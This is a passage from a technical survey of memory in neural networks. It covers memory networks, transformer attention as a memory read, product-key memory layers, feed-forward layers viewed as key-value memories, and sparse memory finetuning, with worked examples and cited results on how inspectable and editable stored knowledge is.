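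Results on real data were mixed. Rae and colleagues tested SAM and three dense networks on Omniglot, a collection of hand-drawn characters from 50 alphabets. The networks had to learn the labels of unfamiliar characters as they went along. They did far better than chance with 500 characters, in sequences much longer than any in training, and SAM made the fewest errors. The key-value network also did well on questions about films. But the end-to-end network was only slightly better than an LSTM at predicting news text, and on clinical reports a memory network did worse than a rule that picked the most frequent entity.

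Translation, by contrast, was a real task with plenty of data. Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, and better translations were directly useful.

External memory kept an advantage over transformers on some of its original tasks, but those tasks mattered less to most users than language did. Nam and Seo (2023), in *Neural Attention Memory*, note that transformers often fail to extend a rule to inputs longer than those in training, which the NTM was designed to do. Their own networks, which can overwrite what they store, did better on such tasks than both the DNC and a type of transformer. *Compositional Attention* (2021) cites studies in which certain kinds of logical reasoning required recurrence as well as attention. Nam and Seo add that the older designs needed complicated extras, such as the DNC's link table, and that people came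 to regard these designs as impractical for anything but algorithmic tasks.

### One hop and one attention step

A transformer processes a text in a stack of layers. It starts with one vector h(i) for each position i, made by adding a word's embedding to a vector that marks its place in the text. (Strictly, the positions hold tokens, which can be parts of words.) Each attention layer uses three learned tables, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to turn every vector into a query, a key and a value:

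q(j) = W_Q·h(j), k(i) = W_K·h(i), v(i) = W_V·h(i)

Position j then makes a soft read over all the positions:

a(j, i) = softmax( q(j)·k(i) / √d_k )

z(j) = Σ_i a(j, i)·v(i)

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key, and the softmax runs over i. The layer adds the result to h(j), and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The next layer repeats these steps with the new vectors.

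Each of these steps has a counterpart in the end-to-end memory network:

| Part of the read | One hop in a memory network | One attention step in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What a slot represents | A stored sentence | A position in the text |
| Query | u, one for the whole question | q(j), one for every position |
| Key | m(i), from table A | k(i), from table W_K |
| Value | c(i), from table C | v(i), from table W_V |
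| Attention weight | softmax( u·m(i) ) | softmax( q(j)·k(i) / √d_k ) |
| Result of the read | o = Σ p(i)·c(i) | z(j) = Σ a(j, i)·v(i) |
| Update | u + o | h(j) plus the result, then rescaling and a feedforward network |
| Order | Learned time vectors in keys and values | Position vectors in the input |
| Repetition | Usually three hops | Six layers in each half of the 2017 model |

In every attention layer, the 2017 model also makes eight parallel reads, which Vaswani and colleagues call heads. Each head uses its own smaller tables, and a further table combines the results. The heads can pick up different kinds of information from different places, which a single read would have to average into one vector.

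Dividing by √d_k keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the dot product of two 64-number vectors has a standard deviation of 8. Two slots whose scores differ by 8 would receive weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces that ratio to 2.7 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very sharp weights leave too little gradient to learn from. Sukhbaatar and colleagues probably faced the same problem in 2015, when they removed the softmax at the start of training.

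Despite this close match, the transformer seems to share an ancestor with memory networks rather than descend from them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues described their design as an extension of RNNsearch, a translation model that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had posted in September 2014. RNNsearch used attention to let a recurrent network look back at the source sentence. Vaswani and colleagues cite both designs, but their task and comparisons come from translation.

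### What the transformer left out

The transformer has no separate memory that a controller writes to and revises, so it has no write heads, usage records or temporal links. Its keys and values come from the text it is processing. Each new word adds a key and a value in every layer, but no operation erases or overwrites the earlier ones, so Nam and Seo describe attention as a read-only memory. One benefit is that it can't leave half-erased data in a slot.

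A transformer's traces are harder to follow than those of a memory network. Every slot in the end-to-end memory network encodes a single sentence at every hop, whereas each transformer layer mixes information between positions. From the second layer on, the slot labelled "Paris" may therefore hold information from the whole text, as the slots of an LSTM do.

Transformers also have far more attention weights to inspect. An end-to-end memory network with three hops and twenty sentences in memory computes 60 attention weights per question. In the 2017 transformer, the encoder alone computes 120,000 for a 50-word sentence (six layers, eight heads, and 50 weights for each of 50 positions).

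The transformer stores all its knowledge beyond the current text in its trained weights. As a result, according to Stanford lecture slides (2022), people can't trace this knowledge to a source or reliably edit it.

### Where the stored text went

Some researchers continued to store facts as text outside the network. In 2017, Danqi Chen, Adam Fisch, Jason Weston and Antoine Bordes built DrQA, which answers questions from Wikipedia. All but Chen had also worked on the key-value memory network. In DrQA, an ordinary search program selects five articles that share words with the question. A recurrent network then reads their paragraphs and marks the words that answer the question.

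The key-value network began with a word search called key hashing. DrQA also began with a word search, but it did not reduce the retrieved text to a weighted average of memory slots. Watanabe and colleagues made much the same change on the film questions in the same year.

Later systems combined a document store with a transformer. The best-known method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. It searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. In *Memory-Augmented Transformers*, Omidi, Huang and colleagues (2025) contrast knowledge stored in a model's weights with knowledge kept in an external store. The model can use knowledge in its weights instantly, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation. People can change the external store at any time.

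Lewis and colleagues replaced their system's 2016 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018. When asked about political offices that had changed hands in between, the system mostly named the leader from whichever copy it had. Most of the older memory papers did not test in this way whether a model's answers reflected what was in its memory.

Retrieve-and-read systems store text that people can read, and a log can record which passages the model received. We can be less sure that the model used those passages to answer, or that the store holds all the information it used, because the transformer's weights may already encode the answer.

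### The reasons researchers gave

In the papers discussed here, Weston, Graves and their co-authors do not explain why they moved on from external memory, though they may have done so in talks or interviews. Their later work shows only that several of them turned to the transformer. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), a blog post from the translation company RWS, describes a change that Sukhbaatar and others had made to the transformer's layers. In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* (2020), Rae and Razavi examined whether a transformer that stores its past activations at every layer needs so much memory.

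Inspectability doesn't seem to have influenced the move to transformers much. Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for using attention: the amount of computation, how much of it can run in parallel, and the length of the paths between distant words. They then added, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models". They printed some attention patterns in an appendix, much as the memory-network papers had done.

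Rae and colleagues also judged their designs by speed and accuracy, as did Collier and Beel. Csordás and Schmidhuber chose tasks whose internal workings people could partly follow, but used this to find faults. None of these papers argues for keeping external memory because people can inspect it, or for dropping it because the traces had proved misleading.

### Absorbed or abandoned?

The best argument that the older designs were absorbed is that their main operation is now widely used. Transformers repeatedly compare a query with keys and average the values, as the end-to-end memory network did. Vaswani and colleagues use the phrase "memory keys and values" for the part of their model that reads the source sentence. *Memory Architectures for Deep Learning* (2023) calls the transformer's attention an associative memory, equivalent to a modern form of Hopfield's network. The older designs'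 store of readable text became the document collection of a RAG system.

Some of the researchers involved also see continuity. Weston gave the opening remarks at COLM's *Workshop on Reasoning, Attention & Memory 2* (2025), held ten years after the first. Its organizers write that many of the transformer's components were already in place in 2015, and that the subject "has gone on to dominate the field". They have an obvious interest in this view, but the term-by-term comparison supports it for reading from memory.

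The 2017 transformer had no equivalent of the memory that the NTM and the DNC could write to and revise. Researchers have since found uses for added memory. *LM2* (Kang et al., 2025) adds a memory module to a transformer and tests it on BABILong, which embeds the bAbI stories in long texts. Averaged over the tasks, the model did 86 percent better than a Llama-3.2 model without the module.

Rewritable memory has also returned in some large language models. According to the blog post *Continual Learning and Memory (2)*, Kimi and Qwen3-Next use layers that keep a matrix and update it with a version of the delta rule, which resembles the NTM's erase-and-add write. But like Kohonen's memory, the matrix has no separate slots for a person to inspect.

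## Key-value memory inside the transformer's weights (2019 to 2025)

Separate memory slots returned in 2019, this time as part of the transformer's trained weights. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) replaced the feed-forward network in one or more transformer layers with a table of up to a million keys and values. They wanted a model that could store more without computing much more. They worked at Facebook AI Research, where Weston and colleagues had built the first memory networks.

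### Filled slots and trained slots

Memory layers kept the words "key", "value" and "slot", but training now determined what the slots contained. In the key-value memory network of 2016, a program filled the slots with words such as "Ridley Scott", which training never changed. In a memory layer, the key and the value are both vectors of weights. Lample and colleagues call them "free embedding vectors" because they don't correspond to anything in the input. The keys start as random numbers. Each training step then adjusts the slots that the network has just read to reduce its error in predicting the next word. Nobody chooses a subject for each slot, such as film directors, and no file lists what the slots store.

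This reverses the order of inspection. A person can read the contents of a filled slot first and then check whether the network uses them, but has to infer the contents of a trained slot from the inputs that make the network read it and from the slot's effect on the output. Training again from a different random start would probably store something else in slot 5,000, so a person has to repeat the inference for every model.

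The lookup method doesn't cause this difficulty. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) uses the same kind of table but writes to the slots while the model reads a text, so researchers can trace retrieved information to particular words in that text.

### How product keys find a slot

The sparse access memory that Rae and colleagues built in 2016 used an approximate search index that had to be rebuilt regularly during training. Product keys make the search fast and exact.

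Each key consists of two shorter vectors, called sub-keys, joined end to end. The first comes from one table of sub-keys and the second from another. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the result as a grid, in which the first sub-key gives a slot's row and the second gives its column. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, used a small version with 128 sub-keys in each table, which together address 128 × 128 = 16,384 slots. At each position in the text, the lookup works as follows:

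1. A small learned network turns the position's vector into a query of 256 numbers, and the layer cuts the query in half.
2. The layer compares the first half with the 128 sub-keys in the first table and the second half with the 128 in the second table.
3. It keeps the 16 best sub-keys from each table.
4. It pairs each of the 16 with each of the other 16, which gives 256 candidate slots, and adds up the two scores of each pair.
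5. It makes a soft read over the 16 candidates with the highest totals and ignores all other slots.

Adding the scores works because a dot product splits into parts. If q₁ and q₂ are the halves of the query, and c(i) and c′(j) are the sub-keys of the slot in row i and column j, then

q·k(i, j) = q₁·c(i) + q₂·c′(j)

The following grid uses invented scores for two tables of three sub-keys. Each cell is the total for one slot.

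| | X scores 4 | Y scores 3 | Z scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| B scores 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C scores 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

To read two slots, the layer keeps A and B from one table and X and Y from the other. It then chooses the best two of the four candidates, AX and AY, and reads them with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It can skip row C because the slots in rows A and B both score higher than the slot in row C in every column, so no slot in row C can be among the best two. For the same reason, the best 16 of the 16,384 slots are always among the 256 candidates.

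A full search would need 16,384 comparisons of 256 numbers each, or about 4.2 million multiplications. Product keys need 256 comparisons of 128 numbers each, or 32,768 multiplications, plus 256 additions. That is 128 times fewer multiplications, and the reduction grows with the size of the table. Lample and colleagues estimate that a memory of about a million slots needs roughly a thousand times fewer operations.

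Two features of this design affect how it can be inspected. Each sub-key is shared by a whole row or column of the grid, so changing one alters the keys of 128 slots. The layer also usually has four heads, which share the values but have their own queries and sub-keys. Each slot therefore has four different keys, and anyone inspecting it has to work out separately when each head reads it.

### What the first memory layers achieved

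Lample and colleagues trained their models on 28 billion words of English news. A 12-layer transformer with one memory layer reached a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 16.0 for an ordinary 24-layer transformer, and ran almost twice as fast. The 24-layer model was the size of BERT-large, one of the leading language models in 2019.

They studied the design in more detail with a 6-layer transformer, which had a perplexity of 23.0 without a memory. Replacing one feed-forward network with a memory of 16,384 slots, the size in the example above, made almost no difference. A million slots reduced perplexity to 18.0. The million-slot model processed 35,700 words per second with product keys, compared with 1,200 with ordinary keys.

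A large table helps little if the network reads only a small part of it. In one version with a million slots, the model read 26 percent of them over the whole test set. Normalizing the queries spread them more evenly over the keys and raised this to 80 percent. Anyone picking slots at random from the first version would mostly have picked ones the model never used.

The memory worked best in the fourth or fifth of the six layers and worst in the first. Lample and colleagues suspect that a memory needs more abstract features than the input provides. A memory placed that late is harder to inspect, because by the fourth layer it is difficult to tell which words triggered a read.

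### Ordinary feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that the part of the transformer that Lample and colleagues had replaced was already a memory. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by one table of weights, K, applies a simple function f, and multiplies the result by a second table, V. The formula is almost the same as for a memory read:

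feed-forward layer: f(x·Kᵀ)·V

memory read: softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K acts as a key and each row of V as a value. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, f sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. They call the results memory coefficients, which act like attention weights but don't have to sum to one.

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors had already pointed out the resemblance between feed-forward and attention layers, and in 2019 Sukhbaatar and others merged the two by giving attention a fixed set of trained keys and values. *The Dual Form* also shows that key-value form alone is little evidence that a layer is readable. Gradient descent changes a table of weights by adding products of two vectors, much as Kohonen's memory adds value times key. Any linear layer trained this way can therefore be written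 as a key-value memory of its training examples, however opaque its weights are.

Geva and colleagues also investigated what the keys respond to. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each key, one graduate student then examined the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

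"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word. One key in layer 5 responded mostly to prefixes that ended in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or news coverage. In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns were about meaning. One key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

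To interpret the values, they multiplied each one by the model's output table to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They checked whether the most probable word was the one that actually followed the key's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers, the two words matched for up to 3.5 percent of the slots. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 percent, but the words still differed in more than 96 percent of the slots. The lower layers may represent words differently from the output, in which case this method can't decode their values.

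Most predictions also don't come from a single slot. On 4,000 new prefixes, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's keys were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000 slots. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its slots. The exceptions often involved very common words such as "the", or prefixes of fewer than five words.

The annotations also cover only a tiny fraction of the prefixes that activate a key. If 10 to 50 percent of the keys are active on a typical prefix, an average key is active on 10 to 50 percent of all prefixes. The training data contain over 100 million words, so that is at least ten million prefixes per key, and the students saw only the top 25. The patterns they found describe what activates a key most strongly, and may have little to do with its ordinary contribution to predictions. *MemoryLLM* (2026) avoids part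 of this problem by making feed-forward memory depend only on the current token, so researchers can compute the coefficients for the whole vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

### Later tests of the key-value reading

Results from newer models were less encouraging. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 feed-forward slots from the middle of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One of the researchers looked at the ten texts that activated each slot most, without knowing which method each set of texts came from. Eight slots responded to a concept, six to something superficial such as a particular word, and 36 to nothing recognizable.

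Geva and colleagues' students found a pattern for every key, and the difference in results is probably due largely to the criteria. A pattern in three of 25 prefixes is easy to find, and a key can pass that test even if most of its prefixes have nothing in common. The models also differ in size and in the function f.

Ye and colleagues mainly compared feed-forward slots with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. The autoencoders did about equally well, with 35 of 50 features uninterpretable. In an automatic test, a language model described when a slot was active and then used its description to predict the slot's activity on new text. Feed-forward slots in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder 0.78, but a layer with random weights scored 0.68, so a score of 0.71 is weak evidence that a slot has a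 meaning. When the researchers tried to use the slots to change one attribute of an entity, such as a country's continent, they succeeded about 1 percent of the time, and no more often with the autoencoder.

Researchers also dispute whether the patterns amount to stored facts. After Geva and colleagues' paper, other researchers argued that a fact such as Canada's capital sits in a handful of "knowledge neurons", each corresponding to one feed-forward slot. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search method to grammar and found equally small sets of neurons. In the language model BERT, one neuron was linked to "this" and "that", and another to "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that merely tends to occur with plural nouns.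 Across several such tests, switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's answers.

Stronger edits to the weights had clearer effects, but they did not behave like changes to a fact. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, but the edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. They accept the original finding that many of these patterns are interpretable, so their criticism applies mainly to later work that built on it.

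In the 2016 design, an editor could at least find every entry that needed changing by searching the table for "Ridley Scott". Trained slots can't be searched this way, and *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) cites evidence that several distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact.

In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) questioned whether feed-forward layers are passive stores. In four models with one to nine billion parameters, Yang multiplied the output of one layer at a time by a factor between 0 and 2 and measured how well the model retrieved information from a long text. Removing the last feed-forward layer's output helped in seven of eight combinations of model and task, although removing a layer's output should mostly do harm if the layers only supply stored information. Sixty percent of layers changed their role depending on whether the question used the same words as the text or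 different ones. Because Yang scaled whole layers, the experiment can't isolate a single slot, but it suggests that a slot's contents alone wouldn't tell us whether it helps or hinders an answer.

### *Memory Layers at Scale*

Product-key memory remained a niche design until Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, made it about a hundred times larger. They worked at Meta, formerly Facebook, and presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. They kept the product keys and made four main changes:

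- Three layers of the transformer share one table of values, so the model can consult it at several depths without storing more. Replacing six feed-forward networks instead of three made the model worse, which suggests that it needs both kinds of layer.
- A gate computed from the current input multiplies the result of each read, number by number, before a further table of weights transforms it.
- Each processor holds a part of every value vector, which allows tables too large for one machine.
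- New software for the lookup runs six times as fast as the standard version. This matters because a memory layer does little arithmetic and spends most of its time fetching numbers.

The table compares models built on the same 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, each trained on a trillion tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, and a router sends each token to only some of them. PEER is a related design that retrieves small pieces of a feed-forward network instead of single value vectors. Scores are the percentage of correct answers for Natural Questions and F1 for TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

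| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.3 | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| Memory layers, 1 million slots | 3.4 | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory layers, 64 million slots | 138.7 | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, an ordinary transformer | 7 | 25.1 | 64.0 |

With 64 million slots, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama was trained with ten times as much computation and twice as much text. But the small model needed a lot of storage, since its table alone held about 128 billion numbers.

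The comparison with the mixture-of-experts model is less conclusive. That model scored lower on TriviaQA than the ordinary transformer, despite having almost three times as many parameters. Berges and colleagues used one routing rule in training and another in testing, which may have lowered its scores. PEER's results were close to those of the memory layers, so much of the benefit may come from choosing among very many small pieces, whether or not each piece is a single vector.

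The gains were smaller in a larger model, which had eight billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Memory layers with 16 million slots raised its score on Natural Questions from 25.2 to 27.1, on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.7 to 63.0. The advantage on MMLU was larger early in training (50.1 against 41.4 after 200 billion tokens), so the memory seems to help models learn facts faster. The model with memory layers did slightly worse on one of two programming tests.

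Berges and colleagues don't mention interpretability as an aim. They wanted more accurate facts and hoped that sparse updates would eventually lead to less forgetting, fewer hallucinations and models that keep learning. They looked inside the memory only by plotting how often the model selected each key, which became more even as training went on. They didn't examine what any slot stored, or change or remove slots to see which answers depended on them. Their summary for general readers compares the lookup to a person who "might check notes", but the slots hold learned vectors, not written words.

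### What the design guarantees

The next table applies the five properties of an inspectable memory to a memory layer of this kind.

| Property | What follows from the design | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Readable contents | Nothing, since a slot holds a vector | What a slot stores, on ordinary inputs as well as those that activate it most |
| Traceable reads | An exact list of the slots read at each position, with their weights | Which of the listed slots mattered |
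| Faithful reads | Slots that the model didn't read contributed nothing | Whether changing a slot that it did read changes the answer |
| Local edits | Changing a value has no effect on a text that never reads it | Whether the texts that do read it share only the intended fact |
| Complete store | Nothing, since the other layers are trained on the same text | Whether the model can still answer once the relevant slots are empty |

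Reads from a memory layer are easier to trace than reads from an ordinary feed-forward layer, where hundreds or thousands of slots are active. In the models that Berges and colleagues trained, each lookup reads at most 128 slots (four heads with 32 each), or 384 per token over three layers. The slots' weights still don't measure their contributions, because the gate can amplify or suppress what a slot supplies.

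Later work that trains only selected slots relies on the guarantee about local edits. How useful that guarantee is depends on how many texts make the model read a given slot. If the model used a million slots equally, it would read each one about once every 2,700 tokens, or some 370 million times over a trillion training tokens. That is far too many for a slot to hold only one obscure fact. With 64 million slots, it would still read each one almost six million times. A slot is therefore more likely to hold something that many texts have in common, and an obscure fact is more likely to depend on a combination of slots.

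An average feed-forward key in Geva and colleagues' model was active on at least one prefix in ten. Slots in a memory layer are hundreds of times more selective, which gives them a better chance of having a recognizable meaning, but experiments have to show whether they do. *MoME* (2026), for example, uses 670 pairs of word uses to test whether a model with a related design selects more similar slots when a word has the same sense in both uses than when the senses differ. Designers can also make part of the slot readable from the start, as they did in 2016. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), short sequences of words from the text determine which entries the model looks up, so a person can tell what triggers a read, but the entries are still trained vectors.

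## Updating and reading memory layers (2025 to 2026)

In 2025, researchers began using the separate slots of memory layers to change the knowledge stored in a trained model. The usual methods cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge and abilities as it learns something new. Full finetuning continues training all the weights, almost all of which affect every answer. LoRA, a widely used method that needs less computation, freezes the original weights and trains small tables added to them, but these additions also affect the output for every input. Sparse memory finetuning trains only a few slots, chosen because the model rarely reads them for other texts.

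### Choosing which slots to train

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, introduced the method at Meta, where several of them had also worked on *Memory Layers at Scale*. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters, and a memory of a million slots replaced one feed-forward network in the middle of it. At every position in a text, the model reads up to 128 of these slots. A batch of training text therefore reads thousands of slots, and training all of them still caused forgetting. Lin and colleagues think that some of the slots serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar. They wanted to train only the slots that a batch reads unusually often, which they find in three steps:

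1. They count how often the batch reads each slot.
2. They look up how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, recorded beforehand, read the same slot.
3. They give each slot a score and train the values of the t slots with the highest scores. Everything else in the model stays fixed.

The score is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that are characteristic of a document:

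score(i) = c(i)/C · ln( (B + 1) / (b(i) + 1) )

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, C is the total number of reads in the batch, B is the number of background batches, and b(i) is the number of background batches that read slot i at least once. The following example uses invented numbers for a batch with 1,000 reads.

| Slot | Reads in the batch | Background batches that read the slot | Score |
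|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.0004 |
| Q | 20 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.018 |
| R | 12 | 20 of 1,000 | 0.046 |
| S | 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.035 |

When t is 2, training changes R and S. If training chose slots only by their number of reads, it would change P and Q instead, and a change to P could affect nearly any text. The model still reads all four slots while it processes the batch.

### Learning and forgetting

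To test the method on single facts, Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions as statements and trained the model on one statement at a time. Each batch was 64 paraphrases of the same statement, and t was 500. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, which the training didn't cover. The model's F1 on it fell by 89 percent after full finetuning, 71 percent after LoRA and 11 percent after sparse memory finetuning, although the model learned the new facts about equally well with each method.

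They also trained the model on 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia articles behind 100 other questions, with t set to 10,000. All three methods reached the same score on those questions, and sparse memory finetuning again caused much less forgetting than the other two.

The comparison isn't quite like for like because each method used the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that suited it best. Sparse memory finetuning used plain gradient descent, while the other two methods used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. But the optimizer explains only part of the difference. Sparse memory finetuning still forgot the least when all three methods used AdamW. When all three used plain gradient descent, full finetuning learned less and still forgot a lot. One such full finetuning run raised F1 on the new facts to 0.56 but cut F1 on Natural Questions to 0.05,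 compared with 0.14 in runs that had hardly changed the model.

When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch had read, instead of only the selected ones, the model forgot more without learning more. Ranking the slots by reads alone also increased forgetting, especially with t at 50. The model also forgot more when they used the TriviaQA statements as the background text, because the ranking no longer protected slots that the model needs for other subjects. Anyone who edits a model this way therefore has to decide in advance which knowledge to protect.

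### How many slots a fact needs

Lin and colleagues also examined which slots a fact depends on. For each fact, they listed the slots that the model reads both for every paraphrase and when it answers the question. This list, which they call the core set, typically contained 100 to 500 slots. The table shows three of their examples, with the smallest t that let the model learn the answer.

| Fact | Slots in the core set | Smallest sufficient t |
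|---|---|---|
| The swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban | 477 | 25 |
| The cat in the TV series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

Judging by how often a model reads each slot, an obscure fact is likely to depend on a combination of slots, and the results fit this estimate. They also mean that a person can't look up a single slot for the cat in *Rising Damp*. Even with t at 25, an edit changes 25 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. With t at 500, learning all 1,000 facts could change up to half of the million slots.

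In a sample of sentences, the model tended to read the slots selected by the TF-IDF score at the same words where it read the core set, often at the edges of names. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the score finds slots that matter for the fact. They didn't decode what any slot stores. All paraphrases of the *Rising Damp* statement are also about television and a cat, so some core-set slots may represent these general subjects. Comparing the core sets for statements about two different TV cats would help separate the general slots from the specific ones.

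Because training changed only the selected slots, any new answers must have come from those changes. This is good evidence that memory slots can carry a new fact, but not that the facts the model learned in its original training are stored in the slots it reads when it recalls them.

### Adding memory to existing models

Lin and colleagues used a model built with a memory layer. Most models don't have one, so a group at the University of Michigan tried adding memory to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a public model with half a billion parameters. In the first of two papers, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three of the model's feed-forward networks with memory layers. The replacement damaged the model, so before teaching it anything new, they trained the memory layers on general conversations, a stage they call "healing".

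They also proposed another score for choosing slots, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

score(i) = p(i) · ln( p(i) / p₀(i) )

Here p(i) is the slot's share of the reads in the batch and p₀(i) is its share in the background text. A slot with 2 percent of the reads in the batch and 0.1 percent in the background scores 0.02 · ln 20, or about 0.06. A slot scores zero if its share is the same in both.

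On TriviaQA, the TF-IDF score preserved more of the model's performance on Natural Questions, while the KL score gave more stable results on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Full finetuning learned comparatively little in the same number of steps and did worse on arithmetic problems afterwards. This evidence is weak because Goyal and colleagues published the results as curves without a table of scores and name different target tasks in different parts of the paper.

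The second paper, by Gupta and colleagues, has more reliable numbers. They trained the same model on 60,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and compared replacing three feed-forward networks with memory, as before, to keeping the networks and adding the memory's output to theirs. Each training step changed at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each layer. The table shows averages over several training runs.

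| Method | Medical questions (% correct) | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | TriviaQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory replaces networks, KL score | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory added, KL score | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF score | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

With added memory and the KL score, the model forgot almost nothing but improved by only 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as with LoRA or full finetuning. With the TF-IDF score that Lin and colleagues used, it learned almost nothing. Also training the strength of the memory's output raised the gain with the KL score to 3.4 points, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 22.3 percent. The method had nearly avoided the trade-off between learning and forgetting in the experiments at Meta,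 but it didn't in this model. This model was smaller, its memory was added late and had far fewer slots, and answering exam questions may take more than storing facts.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of updating only a few slots from the effect of adding the memory. Testing the model after adding the memory but before the medical training would have shown how much each contributed.

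The updates were also sparse only within a single step. Training took about 11,000 steps, so each slot would have changed about 350 times if the choices had been spread evenly. A run of that length leaves no short list of changed slots for a person to examine.

### Writing to slots while the model runs

In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Tianyu Zhao and Llion Jones of the company Sakana AI describe a memory layer that updates its slots as the model reads. At each token, the layer finds eight of its 262,144 slots with product keys and averages their values. It then compares this average with a target vector computed from the next token. After every 512 tokens, it moves the slots it has read towards their targets:

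V_new(i) = V(i) + (1/N(i)) · Σ_t g(t)·w(t, i)·[target(t) − read(t)]

V(i) is the value in slot i, w(t, i) is the slot's attention weight at token t, N(i) is the number of times the layer read the slot, and g(t) is a gate between zero and one.

Suppose two slots hold the values 0 and 20 and each has a weight of 0.5, so the layer reads 10. If the target is 30 and the gate is fully open, each slot rises by 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the next read returns 20. A second update brings the read to 25. With eight equally weighted slots, one update would remove only an eighth of the error, and four would remove 41 percent. Some of the old content remains, as it does after a soft write in a neural Turing machine.

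This may be why the model benefited from reading a text more than once. Zhao and Jones hid five six-digit numbers in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked the model for one of them. In many cases its accuracy was below 10 percent after one reading and above 50 percent after two. Further readings raised it above 70 percent. The model could also find numbers in texts of 128,000 tokens, 32 times as long as those it had trained on.

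Zhao and Jones traced one of these answers back to the text. For each digit, they listed the 16 slots that the model read in two memory layers, along with the token each slot had last stored and the surrounding words. For the first digit, only seven of the 16 slots had last stored the right digit from the right place. Others held digits of other hidden numbers or unrelated words, such as part of a phrase about a bottle of water. For every later digit, most of the slots were right. The model answered correctly, and they conclude that agreement among many slots made up for errors in some.

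Each label in this display names only a slot's latest content, but the slot also keeps remnants of earlier content, and several tokens can change the same slot in one update. On long documents, about 84 percent of the reads in a 32,000-token stretch went to slots that the model read more than once.

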